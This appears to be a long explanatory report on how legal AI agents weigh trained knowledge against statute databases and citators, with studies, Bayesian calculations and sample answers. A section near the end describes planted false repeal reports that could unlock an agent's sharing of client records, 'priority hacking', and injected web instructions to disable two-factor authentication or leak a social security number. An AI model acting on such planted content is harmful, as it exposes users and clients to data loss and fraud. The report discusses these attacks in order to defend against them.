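Some newer citators use language models to do the editors' reading. Demir and Canbaz tested this by giving four models from 2025 the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case. The models had to choose one of five broad categories, or one of about sixteen detailed labels. Hellyer's assessments served as the answer key, and any label he had accepted counted as correct.

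Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad categories, with 79.1%, though always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65.3%. GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed labels, with 67.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 21 of the 30 relationships in which a court had invalidated the earlier case, and wrongly put about four others in that category. It also recognised half of the ten neutral citations that a commercial citator had wrongly marked as negative.

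These models had an easier task than a working citator because the researchers had already found the right paragraphs. But newer models would probably do better, and a model that misses nine of 30 invalidations is not clearly worse than the editors in Hellyer's study.

Filevine's citator checks a passage that the user highlights, rather than the whole case. It follows citations and also searches for opinions with similar reasoning, so it can find two decisions that contradict each other without either citing the other. A traditional citator can't find these conflicts because there is no citation to label. But a user who checks one holding in Filevine may not learn that a higher court reversed the case on a different holding. Filevine's managers told Legal Tech Monitor that this could happen, and that they had not tested whether highlighting the full opinion would prevent it.

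### A statute without the decision that limits it

A tool can return the current, correct text of a statute and still mislead an agent. In *Reasoning Over Recall*, Kannan tested this with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 239 questions about hearsay, trademarks and the reach of a court's jurisdiction. The models answered once without documents and once with the governing statute. The retrieval system was designed to leave out the Supreme Court decision that modifies the statute.

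The models' accuracy fell from 87% without documents to 78% with the statute, and by 21 points on the hearsay questions. Kannan attributes this to the statute displacing case law the models had already learned. The Federal Rules of Evidence admit some out-of-court statements, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *Crawford v. Washington*, the Constitution can still bar them from a criminal trial. When given the rule, the models applied it without accounting for *Crawford*. Models that Kannan told to read the text strictly lost up to 12.1% in accuracy, while those told to consider wider principles lost as little as 3.8%.

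The drop is easier to accept than the explanation for it. Kannan took the cases from LegalBench, whose hearsay questions ask whether a piece of evidence is hearsay at all, which *Crawford* does not decide. Unless Kannan rewrote the questions, the statute must have confused the models in some other way. The experiment also withheld the controlling decision every time. A good legal database would include that decision, but many official databases hold only statutes and would omit it too.

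### Commercial AI research tools

Legal publishers now sell assistants that search their databases and write an answer with citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on 202 questions in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support.

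| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | about 42% | 25% | 33% |

Several of the errors were about legal status. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled together with *Roe*. The case it cited merely described *Casey* and had not itself been overruled, so checking that case in a citator would not have exposed the mistake. In another answer, it presented a California decision on vehicle searches, *Arturo D.*, as good law while citing the case that had overruled it. It also described a Missouri ban on camping on state land while citing the judgment that had struck the ban down.

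Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and removed any with a red KeyCite flag. If so, readers lost the warning that the case was overruled, but its rule stayed in the answer.

One of the graded errors shows how quickly an answer key can go out of date. Ask Practical Law AI stated that people under a domestic-violence restraining order in the Fifth Circuit could be barred from buying a gun. The answer was wrong when the researchers asked in spring 2024, because that circuit's appeals court had ruled the federal ban unconstitutional. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, which made the answer correct.

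Magesh and colleagues traced 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations at least partly to "inapplicable authority", compared with 34% for Ask Practical Law AI and 23% for Westlaw. That category includes sources from the wrong jurisdiction or court as well as overruled ones, so these figures don't measure status errors alone. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions, including 70 whose answers depended on place or time. Their rates therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary question produced a wrong answer, even in 2024.

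The study predates both Lexis' Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025), as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out. The main comparison since is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), in which lawyers and law librarians graded July 2025 answers to 200 research questions without knowing which product had written them. The legal products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On the overall score, which also covered citation quality, all four beat a group of lawyers working without generative AI.

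These accuracy scores can't be compared with the Stanford hallucination rates, because the questions and the grading differed. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. Vals AI lets a company withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. The published scores may therefore make legal AI tools as a group look more accurate than they are.

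In the Vals results, the legal products cited better sources than ChatGPT, which used open web search by default, leading by six points on average. ChatGPT did better in only one category, questions that needed the latest information, probably because the legal products often search only their own databases. A web search may therefore provide more information about a recent change than a curated collection, but it tends to return the current version when the question is about older law.

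Errors of this kind still reach the courts. Demir cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The tracker can't give an error rate because nobody counts the filings without mistakes, and heavier use of AI would raise the total even if the tools were improving.

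### Reported changes and silent records

When a status tool reports that a provision was "repealed on 1 January 2025", it is returning a recorded change, which is false only if someone recorded a change that didn't happen or attached it to the wrong provision. "In force" is often just what the software prints when it finds no recorded change. That can happen even if the law has changed, because the editors are behind, the database does not cover court decisions, or the query missed the entry.

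The builder can put rough numbers on the difference. Let c be the chance that the provision has changed since the model's cutoff, m the share of real changes that the record misses, and f the share of unchanged provisions that it wrongly lists as changed. Then:

P(changed, given a silent record) = c × m / (c × m + (1 − c) × (1 − f))

P(changed, given a reported change) = c × (1 − m) / (c × (1 − m) + (1 − c) × f)

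The table applies this to a record that misses a third of all changes and wrongly lists 1% of unchanged provisions as changed. Both figures are invented. The values of c correspond to annual change rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, eighteen months after the cutoff.

| Chance of a change before the lookup | After a silent record | After a reported change |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 67% |
| 15% | 6% | 92% |
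| 41% | 19% | 98% |

A record that shows no change is reassuring for a provision that rarely changes, but in a fast-moving area it leaves nearly one chance in five that the law has changed. A reported change is usually right, but it is least reliable where changes are rare, because false entries make up a larger share of all entries there. The miss rate, m, isn't constant. It is 1 for any change made after the database's last update, so the lack of a reported change is no evidence about that period.

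### When the amendment record has gaps

Shah and colleagues tested how language models respond when an amendment record is incomplete. The models were reviewers, usually called LLM judges, which check answers written by other models. A reviewer often receives a line from an amendment record to help it spot outdated citations. If the record has a gap, a good reviewer should still notice the outdated citation from the documents themselves.

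The test used internet standards, because their publisher keeps an exact record. The Internet Engineering Task Force issues numbered documents called RFCs, and its index lists which RFC replaced which. RFC 2821, on sending email, gave way to RFC 5321, for example. Shah and colleagues drew 48 such replacements and wrote four short answers for each, all to a question of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this subject?":

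- An outdated answer cites the old RFC after its replacement.
- A control cites the new RFC on the same date, which is correct.
- A date control cites the old RFC on a date before the new one existed, which is also correct.
- A decoy comes from another pair of documents, in which the newer RFC only updates the older one. The answer cites the older RFC, which is still in force, so it is correct too.

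The date controls identify reviewers that object to every old document. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated answers but also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls. The decoys identify reviewers that object whenever a newer document on the same subject exists.

The reviewer saw the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both documents. The researchers had removed the sentences that mentioned the replacement, so the reviewer had to infer it. In some runs, the reviewer also received a line from the record. To damage the record, the researchers deleted a random half of the 48 links, and the line for a deleted link read "in force". A reviewer got credit for catching an outdated answer only if it said that another document had replaced the cited one.

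With a correct record, three of the four models caught all 48 outdated answers and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A simple lookup in the record would also have caught all 48, so these results reveal little about the models. The next table shows the 24 outdated answers whose link was missing, none of which a lookup would catch.

| Reviewer | Documents only | Record line: "in force" | Record line: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Warning that the record is incomplete |
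|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 answers from the documents alone, but only one when it had the same documents plus the damaged record, which listed the old RFC as in force. All four models caught fewer answers with the record, and none caught an answer with it that they had missed without it. The result held when the researchers deleted a different random half of the links, though the two halves shared 12 links.

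The line "no replacement recorded" was true, yet it did nearly as much damage as the false "in force", so the problem can't simply be that the models believed a false statement. Most of the missed answers also passed without comment. When the researchers later let the reviewers report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24, and none of the other three models did so for more than three. A reviewer that reports no conflict may therefore have noticed one or missed it.

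Labelling the record as an unverified note, or warning that it might omit replacements, restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude had lost only eight catches, too few for its recovery to reach significance. But the false alarms also returned. The table shows how many of the 48 decoys each reviewer wrongly flagged as replaced or not yet published.

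| Reviewer | Documents only | Record line: "in force" | Record labelled as unverified | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was correct for every decoy, so a reviewer that weighed it against the documents would have kept the numbers in the second column low. Three of the models seem instead to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents. A warning about gaps therefore reduces missed repeals but adds false alarms, and its value depends on which error does more harm.

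A few of the false alarms are defensible. For example, RFC 8210 introduced a new version of a protocol but formally only updated the older document, RFC 6810. All four models flagged RFC 6810, and a reader who wanted the current protocol might agree with them.

The reviewers also seem to have judged partly by how similar the documents looked. They wrongly flagged a decoy only when its two titles were nearly identical, and Gemma caught only two of the 15 replacements whose titles differed. A new RFC usually repeats much of the old one's abstract, which makes a replacement fairly easy to infer. Law is less uniform, since an amended regulation may keep its title but a court order suspending that regulation looks nothing like it.

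The experiment was small, and it tested reviewers of finished answers about technical standards rather than agents doing legal work. The standards were replaced as whole documents, so it did not cover partial amendments, which are common in law. The researchers deleted links at random, whereas real records tend to miss the most recent changes. In the pilot, which had a different set of missing links, Claude Opus 4.5 kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the documents, so the ranking of the models could easily change.

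The test was easier than an agent's usual situation in one respect, because the reviewer was always given the newer document. When a statute database misses an amendment, the agent typically sees only the old text, and nothing contradicts it except what the model may remember from training.

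## Deciding which source to follow

Sometimes the model's answer and the tool's result conflict even when the date, place and version all match. For the tenant's hardship objection, the model's answer is that a signed letter is required, but according to the database an email is enough. Researchers and developers have taken four positions on what an agent should do next: follow the supplied source, weigh the two by confidence, choose according to the task, or report both and let a person decide.

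### The four positions

Many RAG systems follow the supplied source by default. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) based its standard prompt on those of two popular RAG libraries. That prompt tells the model to answer from the retrieved text and doesn't mention that the text could be wrong. Prior and colleagues went further and told their models to answer only from the legal texts provided.

This makes sense because the source is usually newer than the model, and a lawyer can check an answer against a text but not against a model's weights. In the earlier example of a search service that is right 95% of the time, the search was right in about eight of every nine cases where either it or the model was right, but not both. But an agent that always follows its source repeats all of that source's errors. If it had looked up the American non-compete rule in January 2026, it would have told a worker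 that the ban was in force, even if the model remembered the court order that set the ban aside.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* that a model should weigh how much trust each source deserves. In their example, a model trained on data from 2022 names Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, and a retrieved article names Keir Starmer. They argue that always preferring the article would make the model a mere search-and-summarize tool, while always preferring the model's own answer would defeat the purpose of retrieval. The main objection to weighing is that the model's confidence is often poorly calibrated and doesn't reflect changes in the law after its training cutoff.

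In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the right use of a passage depended on the task, which supports choosing a source according to what the user asks. If a user asks what the 2021 translation of the Civil Code requires, the agent should answer "a signed letter", although the law has since changed. But a user who asks whether an email is valid wants to know the current law. The agent can therefore tell from the task whether the conflict matters. When the user wants to know the law, as most users of a legal agent do, the agent still can't tell from the task which source is correct.

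Reporting both answers lets the person who bears the consequences decide, and that person may know something the agent doesn't, such as the date of the email. But a tenant is usually less able than the agent to judge how reliable a database is. Two answers side by side also look equally likely, even if one is ten times more likely than the other. And people stop reading questions that come too often. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, warns that asking users to confirm trivial steps could teach them to approve everything.

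An agent can combine these positions. It can use the task to decide whether it has a conflict to resolve, weigh the sources to find the more likely answer, and involve a person when the remaining risk justifies interrupting them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish guidance that covers tool results, though most of it concerns instructions that arrive through a tool rather than facts.

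OpenAI ranks messages by authority. Its own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool messages have no authority, so a model should treat a command inside a search result as information about the page. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a post from March 2026, describes the ranking as a way to decide which instructions apply, so the ranking isn't a reason to disbelieve the page. An agent shouldn't obey a command in a statute database to send an email, but it can still rely on the database for the wording of section 574b.

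The Model Spec also asks models to judge how trustworthy a tool is, and asks developers to describe their tools well enough to make that possible. It ranks a configuration file in the user's project above a stray file in a downloads folder, and advises against trusting a random web page. That advice makes sense for commands, but applying it to facts would rule out most web searches.

One of OpenAI's examples comes close to a conflict between trained knowledge and a tool. A user asks the model to carry out the security procedures on a company wiki, where an attacker has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should notice that this contradicts normal security practice and ask the user before changing anything. Its trained knowledge doesn't show whether the page is genuine, but it is enough reason to pause.

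This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates since then. The latest, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes mention no change to how models should treat tool results.

Anthropic's guidance is more useful on questions of fact. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. It also treats instructions in documents, tool results and replies from sub-agents as information.

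Trusting a tool until it shows a clear fault suits a code executor better than a statute database, because a model can often redo a calculation but can't tell from the text alone that a statute is outdated.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules. They make exceptions when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, and when the lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. All three exceptions can apply to an agent that files objections or pays claims based on a reported status, so its builder has good reason to give it a fixed procedure. Neither company's guidance includes the numbers such a procedure needs, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described.

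### An early rule that compares probabilities

Wu, Wu and Zou proposed a numerical rule in 2024. They collected more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by small or large amounts. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. When the document gave 45 mg, the model switched to 45. When it gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model stayed with 20.

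In general, the further the false value was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. This offers little protection in law, where an outdated provision may differ from the current one by a single word. Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they had been confident in their own. Wu and colleagues built their rule on this:

1. Ask the question without the document, and record the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer.
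2. Ask again with the document, and record the same average.
3. Keep the answer with the higher average.

The raw averages are hard to compare because answers based on a document nearly always have a high probability, so an improved version compares percentiles, or how high each average ranks among others of the same kind. The table shows its effect on cases in which only the model or only the document was right. Each kind made up half of these cases. The paper gives each type of error as a share of all of them, so the table doubles the figures to show the error rate within each kind.

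| Model | Rule | Accuracy | Correct model answers abandoned for the document | Correct documents rejected for the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 61.5% | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Percentiles | 75.4% | 21% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 53.9% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Percentiles | 70.1% | 22% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | None | 50.0% | 53% | 4% |
| Llama 3 | Percentiles | 64.9% | 22% | 38% |

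The probabilities contain useful information. When the researchers instead restored the model's own answer at random, until this caused the same number of errors with correct documents, accuracy was only 57.5%.

The gain from the rule depends on how often the document is wrong. For GPT-4o, the rule saved about 39 in every 100 correct answers when the document was wrong, and lost about 13 in every 100 when it was right. If those rates hold elsewhere, the rule lowers overall accuracy whenever the document is wrong in fewer than about a quarter of conflicts. In the example of the 95% search service, the document is wrong in about one in nine conflicts, so adding the rule to a good statute database would probably make the agent less accurate.

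The rule also has no way to measure how old the model's knowledge is. Without the document, GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of questions about news from March 2024 correctly, but it gave its answers an average probability of 47%. A model that had learned the old section 574b thoroughly would be even more confident.

Later experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Wallat and colleagues suggest that newer models haven't solved this on their own. Prompts help a little. In *ClashEval*, a model relied less on the document when the prompt asked for reasonable judgment than when it demanded strict adherence, but such a prompt doesn't include how often the document is wrong. A better rule has to account for how quickly the law changes and how often the tool errs.

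### Combining the two by Bayes' theorem

The formulas for reported changes and silent records in the previous section are applications of Bayes' theorem, which shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. They become simpler with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so 80% is odds of 4. Let C mean that the model's answer does not match today's law. Let d be the tool's detection rate, the share of such cases in which it reports a change, and f its false-report rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer is still right but the tool reports a change anyway. In odds, the denominators of the formulas cancel, which leaves:

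odds of C after a report = odds of C before × d / f

If the tool reports no change:

odds of C after silence = odds of C before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Here is the calculation for an answer like the one on the tenant's letter. All the numbers are illustrative.

1. At its cutoff, the model was 95% sure that the objection needs a signed letter. Comparable provisions change at 5% a year, and 1.5 years have passed. The answer is now worth 0.95 × 0.95^1.5, or about 88%.
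2. The chance that it is wrong today is therefore 12%, and the odds are 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.137.
3. The database detects 90% of changes and falsely reports 1%, so a report multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.01, or 90.
4. The new odds are about 12.3, which is a probability of about 92%.

The model was 95% sure of its answer, but one conflicting report from a decent database lowers the chance that the answer is right to about 8%. The report is more likely to be right because false reports are much rarer than real changes, even in an area of law where only one provision in twenty changes each year.

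The 12% includes both the chance that the model was wrong all along and the chance that the law changed after the cutoff. The calculation assumes that the database would reveal either. If it flags only changes made after the cutoff, the agent should start from 7%, and the result falls to 88%.

The 92% is the chance that the old answer is wrong. The chance that the database's new wording is current is slightly lower, because there may have been a second amendment since its editors last updated it. If they did so six months ago and the chance of an amendment is 5% a year, the chance that the returned text is today's law is about 90%.

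### When the tool shows no change

In the opposite case, the model recalls that a provision was repealed, but the tool shows it unchanged. This can happen when the training data is more recent than the database's last update. Suppose the model is 90% sure of the repeal, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the record catches 90% of changes and wrongly shows a change for 1% of unchanged provisions, finding no change multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.10. The odds fall to 0.91 to 1, so the repeal is about 48% likely. If the record catches only half of all changes, the repeal is still about 82% likely.

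| Share of changes the record catches | Silence multiplies the odds of a repeal by | Chance of a repeal, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 82% |
| 0% | 1.01 | 90% |

A reported change is therefore strong evidence, and silence is weaker. With the 90% record, a report multiplies the odds of a change by 90, and silence divides them by about ten. The record would have to catch about 99% of all changes for silence to count as much as a report.

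The bottom row applies to a record that doesn't cover the kind of change in question. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations did not cover the court order against the non-compete rule, so a model that remembered the order should not have become less confident when it found the rule still in the Code.

The 50% row resembles the test by Shah and colleagues, in which the damaged record lacked half its links. A reviewer that was 90% sure from the texts should have stayed about 80% sure after seeing the record's entry. Nobody had told Gemini 3.1 Pro that half the links were missing, but it treated the entry as nearly conclusive, which would be right only if the record were almost complete.

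### What the agent should do with a 92% belief

An agent can believe the tool and still act on the old rule. Suppose losing the right to object would cost the tenant €10,000, and a signed letter costs €5 to send. If the agent relies on the reported change and sends only an email, the objection has an 8% chance of failing, an expected loss of €800. A signed letter meets both the old and the new requirements. The agent should send the letter, although it thinks an email would very probably be enough.

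In general, let L_r be the loss from acting on the reported status if it is wrong, and L_t the loss from acting on the trained answer if that is wrong. Acting on the report has the lower expected loss when:

P(report is right) > L_r / (L_r + L_t)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the agent should follow the source more likely to be right. If following a wrong report would be nine times as bad as ignoring a correct one, the threshold is 90%. With the tenant's numbers, it is 10,000 / 10,005, or 99.95%, which almost no tool could reach with one lookup.

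The options may also change as the deadline approaches. If the deadline is tonight, a letter won't arrive in time, and the email with a 92% chance is much better than no objection. For another user, following the old rule may be the riskier choice. A landlord who sues because the tenant only sent an email could lose the case and have to pay for it, so the reported change matters to the landlord even at a much lower probability.

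### When a further check pays

Before acting, the agent can usually look somewhere else. Let q be the probability that its preferred answer is right, L the loss if it is wrong, s the share of such mistakes that the check would catch, and k the cost of the check, including delay. If the check doesn't raise false alarms, it pays when:

k < s × (1 − q) × L

The table uses q = 92% and s = 90%, with invented prices for a second lookup and for a lawyer.

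| Loss if the agent is wrong | Most the check is worth | Second lookup at €1 | Lawyer at €200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €0.72 | No | No |
| €1,000 | €72 | Yes | No |
| €200,000 | €14,400 | Yes | Yes |

The last row uses the stakes from the auditor's case. If the agent is 92% confident, a lawyer is worth the fee once the potential loss exceeds about €2,800. If the repeal is 48% likely, the agent is almost guessing, and a lawyer is worth the fee for any potential loss above €500. A second lookup takes so little effort that an agent should make one in nearly every real conflict about legal status.

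An agent's choice of source matters more than how many results it retrieves. Tang and colleagues propose that models check a claim against a trustworthy outside source while they work. That would be the official gazette for an amended statute, and the court's own orders for a rule it may have suspended. More results from the same search are a poor substitute. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the prompt, GPT-4o followed a false answer less often (38% of cases, down from 58%), but Claude Opus followed a correct document less often (78%, down from 90%).

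### How the assumptions can fail

Multiplying odds is valid only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose the model is 90% sure of a repeal, and two records that each catch 90% of changes show no repeal. If the records are independent, the chance of a repeal falls to 48% after the first record and 8% after the second. If the second record copies the first, it adds no evidence and the chance stays at 48%. Many legal websites reuse the same official data, so an agent that counts each website as separate evidence will often overestimate how strong its evidence is. The model isn't fully independent either, because its training data may include an old copy of the database it is now checking.

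Errors in the model's confidence matter much more when the tool reports no change. If the model's 95% confidence about the law at its cutoff should have been 70%, a change reported by the tool is 98% likely instead of 92%, and the decision stays the same. But suppose the model remembers a repeal with 90% confidence, and a record that catches 90% of changes doesn't show it. The repeal is then 48% likely, but only 13% likely if the model's confidence should have been 60%. An agent should therefore have evidence that the model's confidence is calibrated before it lets the model's memory outweigh a record that shows no change.

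For a reported change, the false-report rate matters most.

| False-report rate | Chance that a reported change is real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 3% | 80% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 10% | 55% |

Builders will find it hard to measure such small rates. If they look up 100 unchanged provisions and the tool reports no false changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The rate is probably very low for a structured entry in an official amendment record that gives the amending act and a date. It may be higher for a web page by an unknown author or a summary by another language model, so the agent shouldn't use one rate for all its tools.

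### False reports planted to unlock an action

An agent that relies on a false-report rate also assumes that errors are accidents. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from sharing a client's records without consent. Someone who wants the records could publish a page or send a document stating that the rule has been repealed. If the agent believes it, the agent will think it can lawfully share records that it would otherwise have withheld.

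Security researchers usually worry about prompt injection, which is text worded as a command in the material an agent reads. A planted false statement about a law's status may contain no command, so a filter that looks for commands won't find it. The altered EU regulations in the test by Molfetta and colleagues worked this way.

For such reports, the false-report rate depends on who could have written the text and who gains if the agent believes it. If attackers planted a false repeal for one in ten unchanged provisions, the rate in the earlier example would rise from 1% to 11%, and a reported change would be only 53% likely to be real. Attackers would also choose the provisions that block something valuable. The agent should therefore be most suspicious of a reported change that permits exactly what the document or someone in the conversation is asking for.

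Tang and colleagues describe a related attack, which they call priority hacking, in which an attacker invents circumstances that make a harmful action seem right by the model's own values. They suggest checking the premise against an outside source, but this works only if the attacker doesn't control that source. The agent should therefore find the official site itself rather than follow a link in the suspicious text. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a page about a tax credit includes instructions to "verify" a user by putting a social security number into a web address. The model should ignore the link and look for official guidance from the tax authority.

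Even a true report about the law doesn't by itself authorize the agent to act. The repeal of a consent rule removes one legal obstacle to sharing the records, but it doesn't show that the client wants them shared, that no other law forbids it, or that the agent has permission. Likewise, the new section 574b makes an emailed objection valid, but only the tenant can decide to object. The agent should use the calculation above to judge whether a report is true, and look to the user and the developer for permission to act on it.

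Askell and colleagues advise more caution towards content that would unlock unusual behavior than towards content that asks for restraint. In their example, Claude can follow an unverified message telling it not to curse, because it would follow that request from anyone. The same asymmetry makes sense for reports about whether a law is in force when the action affects other people or can't be undone. In those cases, a false report that the law still applies causes delay, while a false report that it was repealed causes harm. The asymmetry makes less sense for advice. Askell and colleagues also write that being unhelpful is never trivially safe, and a tenant who is wrongly told that an email is invalid may give up a home.

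Better models still need outside controls. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, resisted direct prompt injection better than before, but that its safety against injection through tools and documents still depended on the permissions and controls around it. The article recommends requiring human approval for payments, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. A legal agent should also need approval for court filings and for notices that start or end a legal relationship.

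### The procedure in order

1. Fix the as-of date, the jurisdiction, the provision and its version. If both statements can then be true, there is no conflict.
2. Check the task. If the user wants to know what a particular text contains, report the text, and mention that it may not be current law.
3. Take the model's answer from before the lookup and reduce its probability for the time since the cutoff.
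4. Establish whether the tool reported a change or merely showed none, and whether it covers this kind of change, including court rulings.
5. Update the odds, using error rates for that tool. Count sources that copy each other as one.
6. If a reported change would unlock an action that affects others or can't be undone, confirm it at an official source that the agent found itself, and get a person's approval.
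7. Compare the losses from each possible mistake, and prefer an action that is valid under both answers.
8. If a further check costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent, make it and return to step 5.
9. Otherwise act on the option with the lowest expected loss, and escalate or abstain if the remaining risk is more than the user has agreed to bear.

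## Telling the user what remains uncertain

By the end of the procedure, the agent has a rule and an estimate of how likely that rule is to be current, but the tenant sees only the final answer. If the answer leaves out a real doubt, the tenant has no reason to check it. If it surrounds a sound rule with warnings, the tenant may give up a valid objection.

### What to disclose

When a conflict has affected the answer, the user needs to know:

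- both claims about the law;
- the source of each claim, and how recent that source is;
- which claim the agent followed, and why;
- what would settle any doubt that remains.

*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as *Task Matters*, defines what counts as telling the user about a conflict. An agent got credit if its final message named a specific alternative and its source, stated which fact the sources disagreed on, reported that evidence had contradicted the agent's first answer, or listed several candidate answers. Phrases such as "please verify" or "this may be wrong" earned nothing when the answer was otherwise unqualified, because they fit any answer equally well.

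The length of the disclosure should depend on how much doubt is left. If the two claims describe different dates, the answer only has to state the date it covers. If an official record shows when the law changed, one or two sentences about the old rule are enough. They are still useful because the tenant will see the old rule in guides, template letters and the landlord's reply.

### A poor and a good answer

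Suppose the tenant asks at the end of February 2025 whether the emailed objection is valid. The following answer reaches the right result but is still poor:

> Your objection is valid because section 574b of the German Civil Code allows text form. Laws can change, and this is not legal advice, so you may want to consult a lawyer.

The tenant can't use this against a landlord who insists on a signed letter, because it doesn't explain why the landlord believes that. It also has no date, and the same words would have been false in December 2024. A better answer would be:

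> Your email is very probably a valid objection. Since 1 January 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code has required only text form, and an email that names you as the sender meets that requirement. I found this in the current text in the statute database. The change was part of the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, which the Federal Law Gazette published on 29 October 2024. Until the end of 2024, the objection needed a handwritten signature. My training data, which ends in mid-2024, contains that older rule, and many guides still repeat it, but it does not apply to an objection sent on 20 February 2025. If the deadline has not passed, you can also post a signed letter, which would settle any dispute about form. I haven't assessed whether your hardship is serious enough for the lease to continue.

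The good answer gives the tenant a statute, a date and a publication to quote to the landlord. The third paragraph limits the remaining risk in a way the tenant can act on without judging how reliable a database is.

### A conflict left open

Sometimes the agent can't settle the matter with the tools it has. Suppose an American worker asks on 10 February 2026 whether a non-compete is void under federal law. The agent finds the FTC's ban in a web copy of the Code of Federal Regulations. It also remembers a court order against the ban, but its search returns no court decisions. It could answer:

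> The federal ban on non-competes is probably not in force, but no document found so far confirms this. A copy of the Code of Federal Regulations, last updated on 8 February 2026, contains the ban with a start date of 4 September 2024. According to this assistant's training data, a federal court in Texas set the ban aside nationwide in August 2024. The Code can keep a rule after a court has cancelled it, so the copy is weak evidence that the ban survived. The chance that the ban is in force is roughly one in ten. The court's order in Ryan v. Federal Trade Commission, or an FTC notice about it, would settle the question. Until you have seen one of them, it would be risky to resign on the assumption that your non-compete is void. Your state's law may also limit the non-compete. Which state do you work in, and what is your job?

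This answer tells the worker that the agent remembers the court order but has not confirmed it, so the worker can see which claim needs checking. It also explains why the two sources could differ. A worker who saw only the two claims might trust the Code because it looks more official.

### Words and numbers

The estimate is given as a number, one in ten, because people interpret words for probability very differently. Rothkopf (2018), in *Litigation Superforecasting Survey Results Part 1*, asked lawyers and users of legal advice to put a percentage on ten phrases lawyers commonly use. Among the 250 responses, "significant likelihood" meant anything from less than 25% to nearly 100%. A lawyer who writes "good prospects" might mean 55%, while the client takes it to mean 73%. People who receive advice tended to give higher percentages than people who provide it. Rothkopf's firm, which funds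 lawsuits, sent out the survey, so the sample may not represent lawyers in general, but the spread of answers is very wide.

University of Virginia School of Law's *What's a "likely" legal outcome?* illustrates the same problem with the example of a lawyer who estimates a two-thirds chance of winning and tells the client "you'll likely win". Fore's *'A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find…'* proposes a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase has a stated probability range, and calls for studies of how lawyers and clients interpret such words.

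A number is more precise than a phrase, but it misleads if the model makes it up while writing. In a pilot with 1,000 case-law questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to pick an answer from a list and state its confidence. When the list lacked the right answer, the model still picked a wrong one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. The agent should therefore take its figure from the odds calculation, using error rates the builder has measured. If nobody has measured them, it is better to state which source is missing than to invent a percentage.

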